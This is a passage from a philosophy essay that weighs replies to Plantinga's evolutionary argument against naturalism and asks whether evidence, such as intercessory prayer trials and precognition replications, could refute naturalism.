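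That reply, Internet Infidels' *Against "Sensible" Naturalism* (2007), also considers dependent beliefs. Plantinga says that the probability of R could not exceed one half even if beliefs were as dependent as possible. This is correct if they are all true or all false together, but other kinds of dependence allow up to two thirds. Suppose there are two chances in three that exactly 750 of 1,000 beliefs are true, with each equally likely to be among them, and one chance in three that none is. Each belief still has a probability of 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. Two thirds would still not help a naturalist much, though, so she mainly needs to dispute the probability of 0.5 assigned to each belief.

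### Whether truth makes no difference

In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Fitelson and Sober (1998) find a mistake in the reasoning that leads to figures like 0.5. Selection will not favour a set of true beliefs over a set of false ones that causes equally useful behaviour, but it does not follow that true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones. Once we know that a storm is coming, a low barometer reading does not change the probability of rain. But rain is still more likely when the reading is low, because low readings usually go with storms. Similarly, true beliefs might usually go with useful behaviour.

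Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, explain why natural selection would favour true beliefs. Suppose an early human believes that a certain mushroom is safe. He will eat it whether or not his belief is true, as Plantinga says. But if the belief is false, he will be poisoned. The belief's truth therefore affects whether eating the mushroom is good for him, even though it does not affect whether he eats it. This is the best answer to the claim that truth is irrelevant to usefulness, provided that the neural state that makes him eat the mushroom really is the belief that it is safe.

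The example of Paul and the tiger requires a different answer, since his false beliefs do keep him alive. Fitelson and Sober reply that evolution depends on which variations actually occur. Zebras did not evolve machine guns to use against lions, because no zebra ever had one. Plantinga shows that we can imagine useful false beliefs, but not that our ancestors had them. Paul's beliefs would also serve him badly in other situations, because if he thinks that running away is the way to stroke an animal, he will never catch a puppy he wants to stroke.

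Draper makes a similar point about the witches. Anyone who believes that this witch is a dangerous alligator also believes, at least implicitly, that this is an alligator and that it is dangerous, so most of the tribe's beliefs are true. In his own example, Draper finds an alligator in his bath. He might survive by believing that it is a dangerous mermaid, but most false beliefs, such as that the bath is empty or that the alligator is gentle, would get him killed. He concludes that R is highly probable if sensible naturalism is true, because on that view beliefs affect behaviour through their content.

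Plantinga's reply begins with the first creature that ever had a belief, which he imagines as a tiny worm. Some neural property helped the worm survive and also caused it to have a belief. He sees no reason why the belief should have been true, or even about the worm's surroundings, since people believe all sorts of things in dreams. Animals do need internal states that track food and predators, but he calls these "indicators" and says they need not be beliefs. A frog's indicators let it catch flies, and the human body tracks its blood pressure without anyone having a belief about it. So a creature in the bath with the alligator could believe it was sitting under a tree eating mangoes, as long as its indicators made it jump out.

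Plantinga says that this belief causes the jump by virtue of its content, because a structure with a different content would not have caused it. That is a very weak sense of "by virtue of". Draper presumably means that a belief guides action in the ordinary way, so that someone who wants to live and believes there is an alligator in the bath gets out, while a belief about mangoes would give them no reason to jump. So Plantinga and Draper disagree about what makes a neural state a belief about alligators rather than mangoes.

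### How beliefs get their content

The British philosopher Stephen Law argues that a belief's content is not independent of the behaviour it causes, in an Analysis article that appears in The Secular Frontier's *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*. Suppose that a man badly wants water, and that this desire and a certain brain state together make him walk five miles south. Law thinks we can tell by reflection alone that the state is much more likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south than that there is water five miles north. So the man's belief is probably true if there is water to the south and he lives, and probably false if the only water is to the north and he dies.

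Law's argument works even if the content of a belief has no effects. Selection favours brain states that lead an animal to water, and those states are mostly true beliefs because the behaviour a state causes limits what its content can be. Law claims only that such limits are plausible and that Plantinga has not ruled them out.

Boudry and Vlerick add that Plantinga treats contents as labels that anyone could attach to any brain state. He compares a belief's content to the fact that a ball was a birthday present, which has nothing to do with why the ball broke a window. They compare it instead to a key on a calculator, since switching the stickers on the 3 and the 4 would not change which number each key enters. They reply to his point about indicators that bacteria survive without beliefs, just as most animals survive without wings, but birds depend on wings because their ancestors took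 to flying. Likewise, they argue, an animal that uses beliefs to guide its actions needs them to be roughly true.

Papineau's theory gives naturalists a fuller account of what limits content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the family of views it belongs to, which hold that content depends at least partly on biological functions, usually meaning what selection favoured something for doing. In Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), one monkey's call makes another monkey act, and the call's content is the circumstance in which that action would aid survival. For example, if the call sends monkeys up trees, and climbing helps when a leopard is near, then the call means that a leopard is near. Similarly, a true belief is one that makes the actions it leads to succeed.

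Papineau was already developing this theory in the 1980s, before Plantinga published his argument, so this answer is drawn from his theory and is not his own reply to Plantinga. If he is right, Plantinga's worm could not have had a useful state whose content had nothing to do with its surroundings, because the circumstances that made the state useful would have fixed its content. The figure of 0.5 would have no basis, since the nature of belief would connect truth with successful action.

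This does not guarantee that most beliefs are true. Suppose a rabbit runs from every rustle, and one rustle in 20 comes from a fox. Running takes little energy and being caught is fatal, so selection may favour a rabbit that is wrong 19 times out of 20. A follower of Papineau could say that the rabbit believes only that there *might* be a fox. Boudry and Vlerick accept that evolution can produce some false beliefs when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. So R is more likely to be true in some areas than in others.

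According to Skeptic Ink (2010), Plantinga considers several accounts of content, including Ruth Millikan's, which resembles Papineau's, and argues that none of them makes R probable. In *Millikan's Reply to Plantinga*, exapologist (2012) reports that Millikan wrote a short reply accusing him of severely misreading her theory.

Kornblith's account of animal knowledge gives some evidence about real animals. He developed it to explain what knowledge is, not to answer Plantinga, so this too is an application of his view. If he is right that we cannot explain the survival of ravens without supposing that they regularly form true beliefs, then R is probable for ravens about the matters that concern them, and people are animals too. Plantinga can say that indicators alone explain the ravens' survival. But then beliefs explain nothing in the very cases where ethologists use them to explain what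 animals do. Lemos (2003), in *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology*, answers Plantinga's challenge directly, defending the view that knowledge is reliably produced belief.

### Whether a low or inscrutable probability gives a defeater

Draper also denies that step 2 follows from step 1. He agrees that naturalists would have a defeater if the probability of R were low, but he thinks the probability is inscrutable, because nobody could have worked out beforehand whether evolution without God would lead to beliefs that guide action by their content. Naturalists start out rationally trusting their faculties. If they then learn something about the origin of those faculties that does not lower the probability of R, they have no reason to stop trusting them.

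Draper points out that theists are in the same position, since the probability of R given evolution alone, with nothing said about God, is also inscrutable, and no theist worries about that. Fitelson and Sober likewise note that few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, and that this is no reason to doubt special relativity.

He is less convincing about the thermometer. He says that if you had good reason to trust it, completely unhelpful information about its origin should not change your mind. But the news that its maker sabotages instruments is helpful, and most people would stop trusting the thermometer even without knowing how many instruments the maker had spoiled. That news is evidence that the thermometer's origin was bad, whereas an inscrutable probability only leaves naturalists ignorant about the origin of their own faculties. Plantinga therefore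 needs the probability to be low if he wants a defeater.

Fitelson and Sober doubt that even the low figure would be enough, because naturalists may have other reasons for believing R. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a pack is 1 in 52, but a player looking at that card should not doubt that she drew it. Plantinga can answer that she is relying on her eyes, which someone with a defeater for R is not entitled to do. In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) replies to four of their objections. He also credits them with helping him find an error in his separate argument that naturalism and evolution are probably false.

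William Talbott, another critic, grants that the probability is low but denies that this gives naturalists a defeater. He imagines 20 scientists who take a drug, XX, that destroys the reliability of everyone except the one with a protective gene. Helen, one of the 20, notices that the others seem to have forgotten their chemistry and to be seeing pink elephants, while her own memories and experiences fit together. Talbott thinks she can reasonably conclude that she has the gene.

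In *It's No Illusion!*, Plantinga replies that we should consider the case from outside. If we learn that Sam has taken XX, we shouldn't trust him, even if everything seems coherent to him. Dreams usually seem coherent while they last, and so do many delusions. Plantinga thinks the chance that an unreliable person's experience would seem coherent is either inscrutable or not far from one half.

Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on that estimate. Before Helen looks around, the probability that she is the protected one is 0.05. Suppose that a protected person's experience would certainly seem coherent. If half of the affected people would also find their own experience coherent, her probability rises only to about 0.1. If one in a hundred would, it rises to about 0.84. In Talbott's version, the affected scientists have a particular delusion that Helen lacks, so she has better evidence than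 the mere coherence of her experience.

Plantinga objects that Helen cannot trust her memory of what the drug does. But she also relies on memory for her belief that she took it, so if she stops trusting her memory, she loses her reason for distrusting it. She therefore cannot consistently use the story about the drug to raise the doubt and then ignore the part that might answer it. This does not prove that her faculties work.

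Plantinga agrees with Talbott about another case, in which someone learns at the same moment that he was exposed to a similar poison as a child and that he received the cure. This person has no defeater. Plantinga says that naturalists are different because nobody has told them about a cure. A naturalist who accepts Law's or Papineau's view of content would disagree, because that view explains why evolution did not make her unreliable.

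### Whether the doubt spreads to every belief

Step 3 moves from doubting R to doubting everything a person believes. But R is the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true, and a reason to doubt that may not be a reason to doubt weaker claims. Fitelson and Sober note that someone who doubts that 90% of her beliefs are true may still have every reason to think that 50% are. They also think we should ask about each subject separately, since evolution might well produce creatures who are good at judging distances and poor at theology. Psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning, which is more surprising if God gave us our minds so that we would know things.

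Oppy told Cottingham that our faculties are reliable in some areas and not in others. In his essay *Naturalism*, he suggests a test for telling these areas apart. When people agree on a subject without colluding, he says, this is compelling evidence that their faculties are reliable on that subject. Politics, religion and philosophy fail this test. Naturalism is itself a philosophical view, and Oppy concedes that naturalists should perhaps not be too confident of it.

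Boudry and Vlerick make a similar point about the theory of evolution. Biologists built it up over generations with fossils, microscopes and mathematics, and it contradicts what people find natural to believe about species. They accuse Plantinga of assuming that if unaided minds are at all unreliable, everything built on them must be too. Their argument defends evolution well, but not naturalism, which nobody has tested with instruments in the same way.

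One version of Plantinga's argument concerns only metaphysical beliefs. Here R is the claim that the faculties producing these beliefs are reliable, and the naturalist has a defeater for naturalism without having to doubt ordinary beliefs, such as that she has hands. Oppy (2022), in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, answers that this R is obviously improbable on any view, because metaphysicians agree about almost nothing. He concludes that any problem this raises for naturalists is equally a problem for theists.

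Oppy does not think it is a serious problem for either of them. Someone can hold 100 metaphysical opinions, each with 60% confidence, and expect about 60 to be true. If they are independent, the chance that 75 or more are true is well under 1%, so by Plantinga's standard she should think herself unreliable. She can still reasonably think each opinion more likely true than not. Oppy calls this "sensible fallibilism". It allows her to believe naturalism, but not to be sure of it unless she has especially good evidence.

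Both replies use evidence about what people agree on, and Plantinga would say that nobody with a defeater for R is entitled to any evidence. So Oppy's division into subjects cannot help someone who already doubts all her faculties, though it does give someone who doesn't yet doubt them a reason not to start.

### How much depends on materialism

Plantinga's definition of naturalism implies nothing about beliefs until he adds materialism to it, and his own figures show how much the addition matters. His figure of 0.41 for the probability of R is for a naturalist who thinks, as he supposes materialists should, that content probably has no effects. A naturalist who is sure that content helps to cause behaviour would put it at 0.9, and one who is sure that it does not would put it at 0.2. In the reply to Draper, Plantinga no longer grants the 0.9, but his argument there relies on the claim that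 any useful brain state could have any content.

Oppy's naturalism includes no theory of belief, so naturalists of his kind may adopt whichever theory turns out best. Adding a theory of content makes a naturalist's view more specific, and so less likely to be true than naturalism alone. But Plantinga is asking whether a naturalist should trust her faculties, given everything she believes about how she came to have them, rather than how probable naturalism is. Theists also add to the bare claim that God exists, since they believe that God wanted creatures who could know things. Fitelson and Sober point out that if God merely set evolution going and let it run, R would be exactly as probable as it is on evolution alone.

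Giving up materialism would not by itself help a naturalist. Suppose thoughts are a basic feature of the world and special laws connect them to brains, as Chalmers thinks laws connect experiences to brains. Plantinga could then ask why those laws pair useful brain states with true thoughts, which would be hard to explain without God. Papineau does not face this question in the same form. He is a materialist, but he thinks what a belief is about depends on when acting on it succeeds, so he needs no separate law to match useful brain states with true beliefs.

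## Whether naturalism can be refuted by evidence

Plantinga argues that naturalists who accept evolution cannot rationally go on believing in naturalism. Other critics complain that no evidence could count against naturalism in the first place. Their complaint takes two forms. The relabelling charge is about the word "natural":

1. Whatever investigators discovered, even ghosts, naturalists would call it natural.
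2. So no discovery could show that something non-natural exists.
3. A claim that no discovery could count against tells us nothing about the world.

The exclusion charge is about evidence:

1. Naturalists let only scientific evidence decide what exists.
2. Scientists follow a rule against supernatural explanations.
3. So naturalists would never accept anything as evidence of the supernatural.
4. So the lack of scientific evidence for the supernatural does not support naturalism.

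A naturalist cannot be guilty of both redefining a discovery as natural and excluding the evidence for it. Calling a ghost natural means accepting that the ghost exists, which a naturalist who excludes the evidence has not done.

### Whether scientists have to assume naturalism

The rule at issue in the exclusion charge is methodological naturalism in science, which has mattered most in American disputes over teaching evolution. Fishman and Boudry (2013) report in *Does Science Presuppose Naturalism (or Anything at All)?* that the US National Academy of Sciences wrote in 1998 that supernatural explanations fall outside science. In 2005 a federal judge relied on the same principle in a case about teaching intelligent design, the theory that living things show signs of a designer. Defenders of intelligent design reply that scientists who follow such a rule have decided against God in advance.

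Scientists can follow methodological naturalism, the rule of seeking only natural explanations, without accepting metaphysical naturalism. Similarly, a man who searches a beach with a metal detector need not believe that there is no glass in the sand. But his failure to find glass is no evidence that there isn't any. Likewise, if scientists cannot detect the supernatural, their failure to find it is no evidence for metaphysical naturalism.

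The philosopher Barbara Forrest (2000), in *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism*, argues from methodological naturalism to metaphysical naturalism without claiming that the first entails the second. She thinks that only someone who knew everything could claim an entailment. But she also denies that methodological naturalism fits every metaphysics equally well. Scientists who follow it at work and believe in the supernatural at home need some other method for finding out about the supernatural, and she argues that nobody has produced one comparable to scientific method, which has succeeded and given people a huge amount of knowledge. From this, and from the resulting lack of evidence for the supernatural, she concludes that naturalism is the only reasonable view, though she rejects the supernatural only tentatively, as most people reject fairies.

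She answers the metal detector problem by arguing that anyone who says a thing exists has to give evidence for it. She also thinks it is not enough that we can describe the thing without contradiction. A chicken with teeth is a real possibility, because chickens carry an unused gene for teeth, but a winged horse is not, because horses have no gene for wings. She says nobody can even specify the conditions that would have to hold for a supernatural being to exist.

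Forrest says that evidence can neither confirm nor disconfirm the supernatural. But she also says that each scientific success makes it less plausible, and that naturalism would gain enormously if biologists made life from non-living materials or neuroscientists fully explained consciousness. These claims conflict. If success would make naturalism more probable, failure must make it less probable, so by her own examples naturalism can lose support. Suppose naturalism has a probability of 0.6, and there is an even chance that neuroscientists will explain consciousness. If their success would raise the probability to 0.7, their failure must lower it to 0.5, because the two outcomes must average 0.6.

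In 2012 Martin Mahner, a biologist and philosopher, defended the stronger view that scientists have to assume metaphysical naturalism. He argued that a chemist who allowed that spirits might interfere with her test tubes, or with her thoughts, could never trust a result. Fishman and Boudry reply that he confuses two claims. Perhaps nobody could do science in a world full of meddling spirits, but it does not follow that scientists must never consider whether there are any. A god who intervened once, two thousand years ago, would leave the rest of nature as regular as before. Advanced aliens could also tamper with experiments, yet scientists do not have to assume there are none. Mahner also calls naturalism a provisional hypothesis that could turn out to be false, but if scientists had to assume it whenever they weighed evidence, they could never conclude that it was false.

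Fishman and Boudry distinguish two versions of the rule. On the intrinsic version, scientists cannot consider the supernatural at all. On the provisional version, scientists usually look for natural explanations because supernatural ones have failed so often, as a doctor considers common illnesses before rare ones. Fishman and Boudry accept the provisional version and list observations that would support the supernatural: prayer regrows amputated limbs, only Catholic prayers work, people keep their mental abilities after their brains are destroyed, or the stars move to spell out a message from God. None of these would be conclusive, since aliens might be playing a prank. But scientists always have to choose between several theories that fit their data, and they choose the one that fits best with the fewest assumptions.

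On this account, "God did it" is a poor explanation because it fits any result equally well. Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes. One theory predicts the third, and another allows all four equally. If the third occurs, it was four times as probable on the first theory as on the second. Evidence could favor a theory about God in the same way if the theory made a definite prediction. Fishman and Boudry admit that nobody can test for a God who leaves no trace, but most religious believers do not believe in such a God.

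### Prayer for heart patients

Researchers have tested supernatural claims of this kind. Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006), in *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, studied 1,802 patients having heart bypass surgery at six American hospitals. They divided the patients into three groups at random:

| What researchers told the patients | Whether the prayer groups prayed for them | Number of patients | Complications within 30 days |
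|---|---|---|---|
| They might or might not receive prayers | Yes | 604 | 52% |
| They might or might not receive prayers | No | 597 | 51% |
| They would receive prayers | Yes | 601 | 59% |

Two Catholic groups and one Protestant group prayed for each patient for 14 days, starting the night before the operation. They knew only the patient's first name and last initial, and they asked for a quick recovery without complications. The nurses and auditors who recorded complications did not know which study group a patient was in.

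Comparing the first two rows tests whether the prayers worked, because patients in both groups were equally uncertain about receiving them. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in complications from about 50% to 40%, a reduction of a fifth. Their results were compatible with anything from an 8% reduction to a 15% increase, which rules out an effect of that size. The patients who knew about the prayers did worse than the others. The researchers could not explain why, but thought it might be chance.

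About 96% of the patients in the trial expected friends, relatives or members of their congregation to pray for them anyway, so the researchers were measuring the effect of additional prayers from strangers. Benson and colleagues wrote that the trial could not show whether God exists or answers prayers. Fishman and Boudry count the lack of evidence for such prayers against the Christian God. How much it counts depends on what a believer expects. Someone who thought that God would heal patients on the list now has a reason to think otherwise. Someone who thinks God would take no part in an experiment has no such reason, but she could not have counted a successful trial as evidence for God either.

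The design allowed for the patients in the first row to recover far better than those in the second. If they had, and other hospitals had found the same, naturalists would have had something to explain.

### Guessing the future

Tests of extrasensory perception are even better evidence against the exclusion charge, because believers helped to design one of them. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people could sense future events. His participants guessed which of two curtains on a computer screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the correct side only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, they were right in 53.1% of 1,560 trials. Luck alone would produce a rate this high in about one in 100 such experiments.

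Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated the experiment with a method agreed by 15 experts who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who did not. The results went into a public database as each participant made them, so that nobody could alter them unnoticed. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time. A later correction addresses errors that James Kennedy found when he audited the project, including departures from the planned procedure.

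Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used the same procedures online in three further studies. They also ran the experiment with a machine making the guesses, to check the equipment for bias, and found none. In the first study, human participants did slightly worse than chance, with 49.48% correct in 37,836 trials. The second study tested whether this was a real effect and again found a rate below chance, 49.65% in 127,000 trials. By luck alone, a result that far from 50% in either direction would occur about once in 77 studies. But the below-chance result did not recur in the third study, where the rate was 50.07% in 217,800 trials.

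None of the three studies reproduced Bem's result. In the largest, the standard error, a measure of how far luck usually moves the result, was 0.11 percentage points. If people could really guess correctly 53.1% of the time, the result would have been about 28 standard errors above chance. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) had already reported three failed attempts to reproduce another of Bem's results, that practice after a memory test improves the score on that test.

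Bem and other researchers disagree. Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries in *Feeling the future* and found a positive effect overall. Walleczek and colleagues give little weight to such analyses because, in many of the included studies, researchers did not fix their methods of analysis in advance. The new experiments are better evidence, since both sides agreed beforehand how to run them.

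Some believers in extrasensory perception blame failed experiments on interference from the experimenter's own psychic powers. Walleczek and colleagues know of no reliable evidence for this. If believers can always give this explanation, no experiment could count against their belief, so they face the same charge of unfalsifiability as naturalists.

Most naturalists thought precognition very improbable, but they did not exclude it by rule in these experiments. Suppose a physicist gives it a probability of one in a million, and then sees results that are ten million times as probable if precognition is real as if it is not. She should now think precognition about 91% probable. Only someone who started with a probability of zero could never change their mind. In practice, results like that would first make her suspect a mistake or fraud, which is one reason the public database and the machine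 guesses matter.

### What would count against naturalism

The relabelling charge is harder to answer because naturalists sometimes relabel things, and are sometimes right to. As Raleigh points out, many serious scientists of Newton's day found gravity too spooky to accept, and nobody now calls it supernatural. But whatever we call gravity, its acceptance refuted the mechanical philosophers' claim that matter changes its speed or direction only when other matter hits it. So we should ask whether a naturalist has made a claim that a discovery could show to be false, not what she would call the discovery afterwards.

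Forrest does badly on this test in one passage, where she says that confirming a supernatural claim would only show that what it described had been natural all along. Fishman and Boudry complain that she sometimes says evidence could overturn naturalism and sometimes denies it. She could withdraw her remark, since none of her four considerations depends on it.

Papineau can give a more definite answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that the idea of a god acting on the physical world is coherent, and that any objection to it has to come from what scientists have found. His case for causal closure depends partly on physiologists' failure to find movements in the body that ordinary physical forces cannot explain. We can infer that, to refute him, physiologists would have to measure the forces acting on a nerve cell, calculate that it should not fire or should fire with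 a certain probability, and find that it regularly does something else when a person makes a decision.

Even this would not be enough, because the cause might be an undiscovered force that also acts outside living things, which Papineau could legitimately call physical by his usual definition. Physiologists would also have to show that the force depends on what the person wants and not on the physical state of the brain. That would be difficult, but they could have found evidence for the mental forces that many Victorians believed in.

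In passages that Forrest quotes from the 1994 essay "Naturalism: Both Metaphysical and Epistemological", Kornblith says that philosophers should take their metaphysics from the best available scientific theories, and that a metaphysics that goes further than science has no support. He gives science priority because its theories have succeeded in prediction, explanation and technology, not for any a priori reason. He rejects dualism because no current research project refers to anything non-physical. He adds that the incompleteness of science does not support dualism, because our ignorance is not evidence about what else exists.

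Those are Kornblith's own statements. They seem to imply that later scientists could overturn his present commitments. This inference is a reconstruction, though his word "currently" suggests it. If psychologists developed a successful theory that referred to immaterial minds, he would have to accept such minds. His physicalism would then be false, but he could go on taking his metaphysics from science and call himself a naturalist. Similarly, a woman who follows the weather forecast may be wrong that today will be dry, but the rain does not refute her habit of following it. A better source of predictions could count against that habit. If people who consulted an oracle kept predicting events that scientists could not, Kornblith's reason for giving science priority would begin to fail.

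Oppy holds his naturalism a posteriori, and so rejects gods and precognition on the evidence. He also says that when relevant experts disagree about a cause, naturalists who are not experts themselves should reserve judgement. If half of all physicists came to accept precognition, a naturalist who followed this advice would therefore stop denying it.

He does not say what should happen if all the experts came to accept precognition. His second claim would then require naturalists to believe in it, while his first, as he explains it, excludes precognition. He could give up naturalism or take precognition off his list of non-natural things. If naturalists could always shorten the list, the relabelling charge would be correct, so an a posteriori naturalist should give up naturalism instead. This too is a reconstruction of his position.

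### Which discoveries would refute which view

The table shows how each of the five test cases, if real, would affect six readings of naturalism. The supposition is only that the thing in each case exists, not that people have some special way of knowing about it. "Refuted" means the reading would be false. "Weakened" means it could still be true, but it would lose some of its support or a rival would become more probable.

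| Reading | Ghosts | God | Irreducible consciousness | Numbers | Non-natural moral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive physicalism: everything is physical or consists of the physical | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Causal-domain naturalism: all causes are natural | Refuted | Refuted | Weakened | Untouched | Untouched |
| Draper's hypothesis: the physical world came first and produced the mental world | Weakened | Refuted | Weakened | Untouched | Untouched |
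| Metaethical naturalism: moral facts are natural facts | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched | Untouched | Refuted |
| Expandable definition: whatever is real is natural | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Research programme: trust only scientific methods as basic | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

The philosophers themselves give some of these verdicts. Oppy says that his naturalism excludes ghosts and gods but leaves open the question of numbers and values, and Rea says that a research programme cannot be false. Most of the other verdicts follow from the definitions, and several are open to dispute.

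**Physicalism, numbers and moral facts.** The existence of numbers or non-natural moral facts would refute physicalism only if physicalism is a claim about everything real. Papineau's version covers only things in space and time, and his argument applies only to things with physical effects. Both cells should therefore read "untouched" for his version.

**Causal-domain naturalism and consciousness.** Naturalists of Oppy's kind can accept irreducible consciousness if it counts as natural, but they would have to give up the versions of their view that explain experience by physical processes. In the worked example with invented numbers, theism and a broad naturalism each started at 0.50. If theists also take experience to be irreducible, its irreducibility rules out only the reductive version of naturalism, and broad naturalism falls to 0.29. If experience also moved our bodies, it would be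 a basic mental cause, and a stricter naturalist would consider naturalism refuted. Chalmers would call the same cause natural. Naturalists can therefore still relabel such a cause as natural unless they say in advance which kinds of cause they exclude.

Draper's hypothesis allows for ghosts of people who once had bodies. But part of his evidence for it is that consciousness depends closely on the brain, and a mind that continued without a brain would remove much of that evidence. A ghost that existed before any matter and made the physical world would refute the hypothesis.

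Goodness could be a natural property even if God exists, so God's existence would not refute metaethical naturalism. It would give the view another serious rival, though, because moral facts might then consist in God's commands, which is impossible if there is no God.

The existence of non-natural moral facts would refute metaethical naturalism, whether or not anyone knew of them. Reliable knowledge of these facts would also weaken causal-domain naturalism and Draper's hypothesis, because theists could explain that knowledge more easily than naturalists could.

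If there were moral facts that no scientific method could reveal, a person who followed Rea's research programme would never find out about them. This would be a serious drawback of the programme, but not a refutation of it.

The relabelling charge is therefore correct about the expandable definition, and nothing could refute the research programme because it makes no claim about the world. Each of the other four readings makes a claim that at least one of these discoveries would refute.

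People can also move from one reading of naturalism to another, as van Fraassen thinks materialists do. Suppose a reductive physicalist becomes convinced that experience is irreducible and decides that all causes are natural, but not all of them physical. Her change of mind is reasonable, provided she admits that physicalism was false. If she then became convinced that God exists and decided that God must be natural too, she would still call herself a naturalist, but she would agree with theists that God exists.
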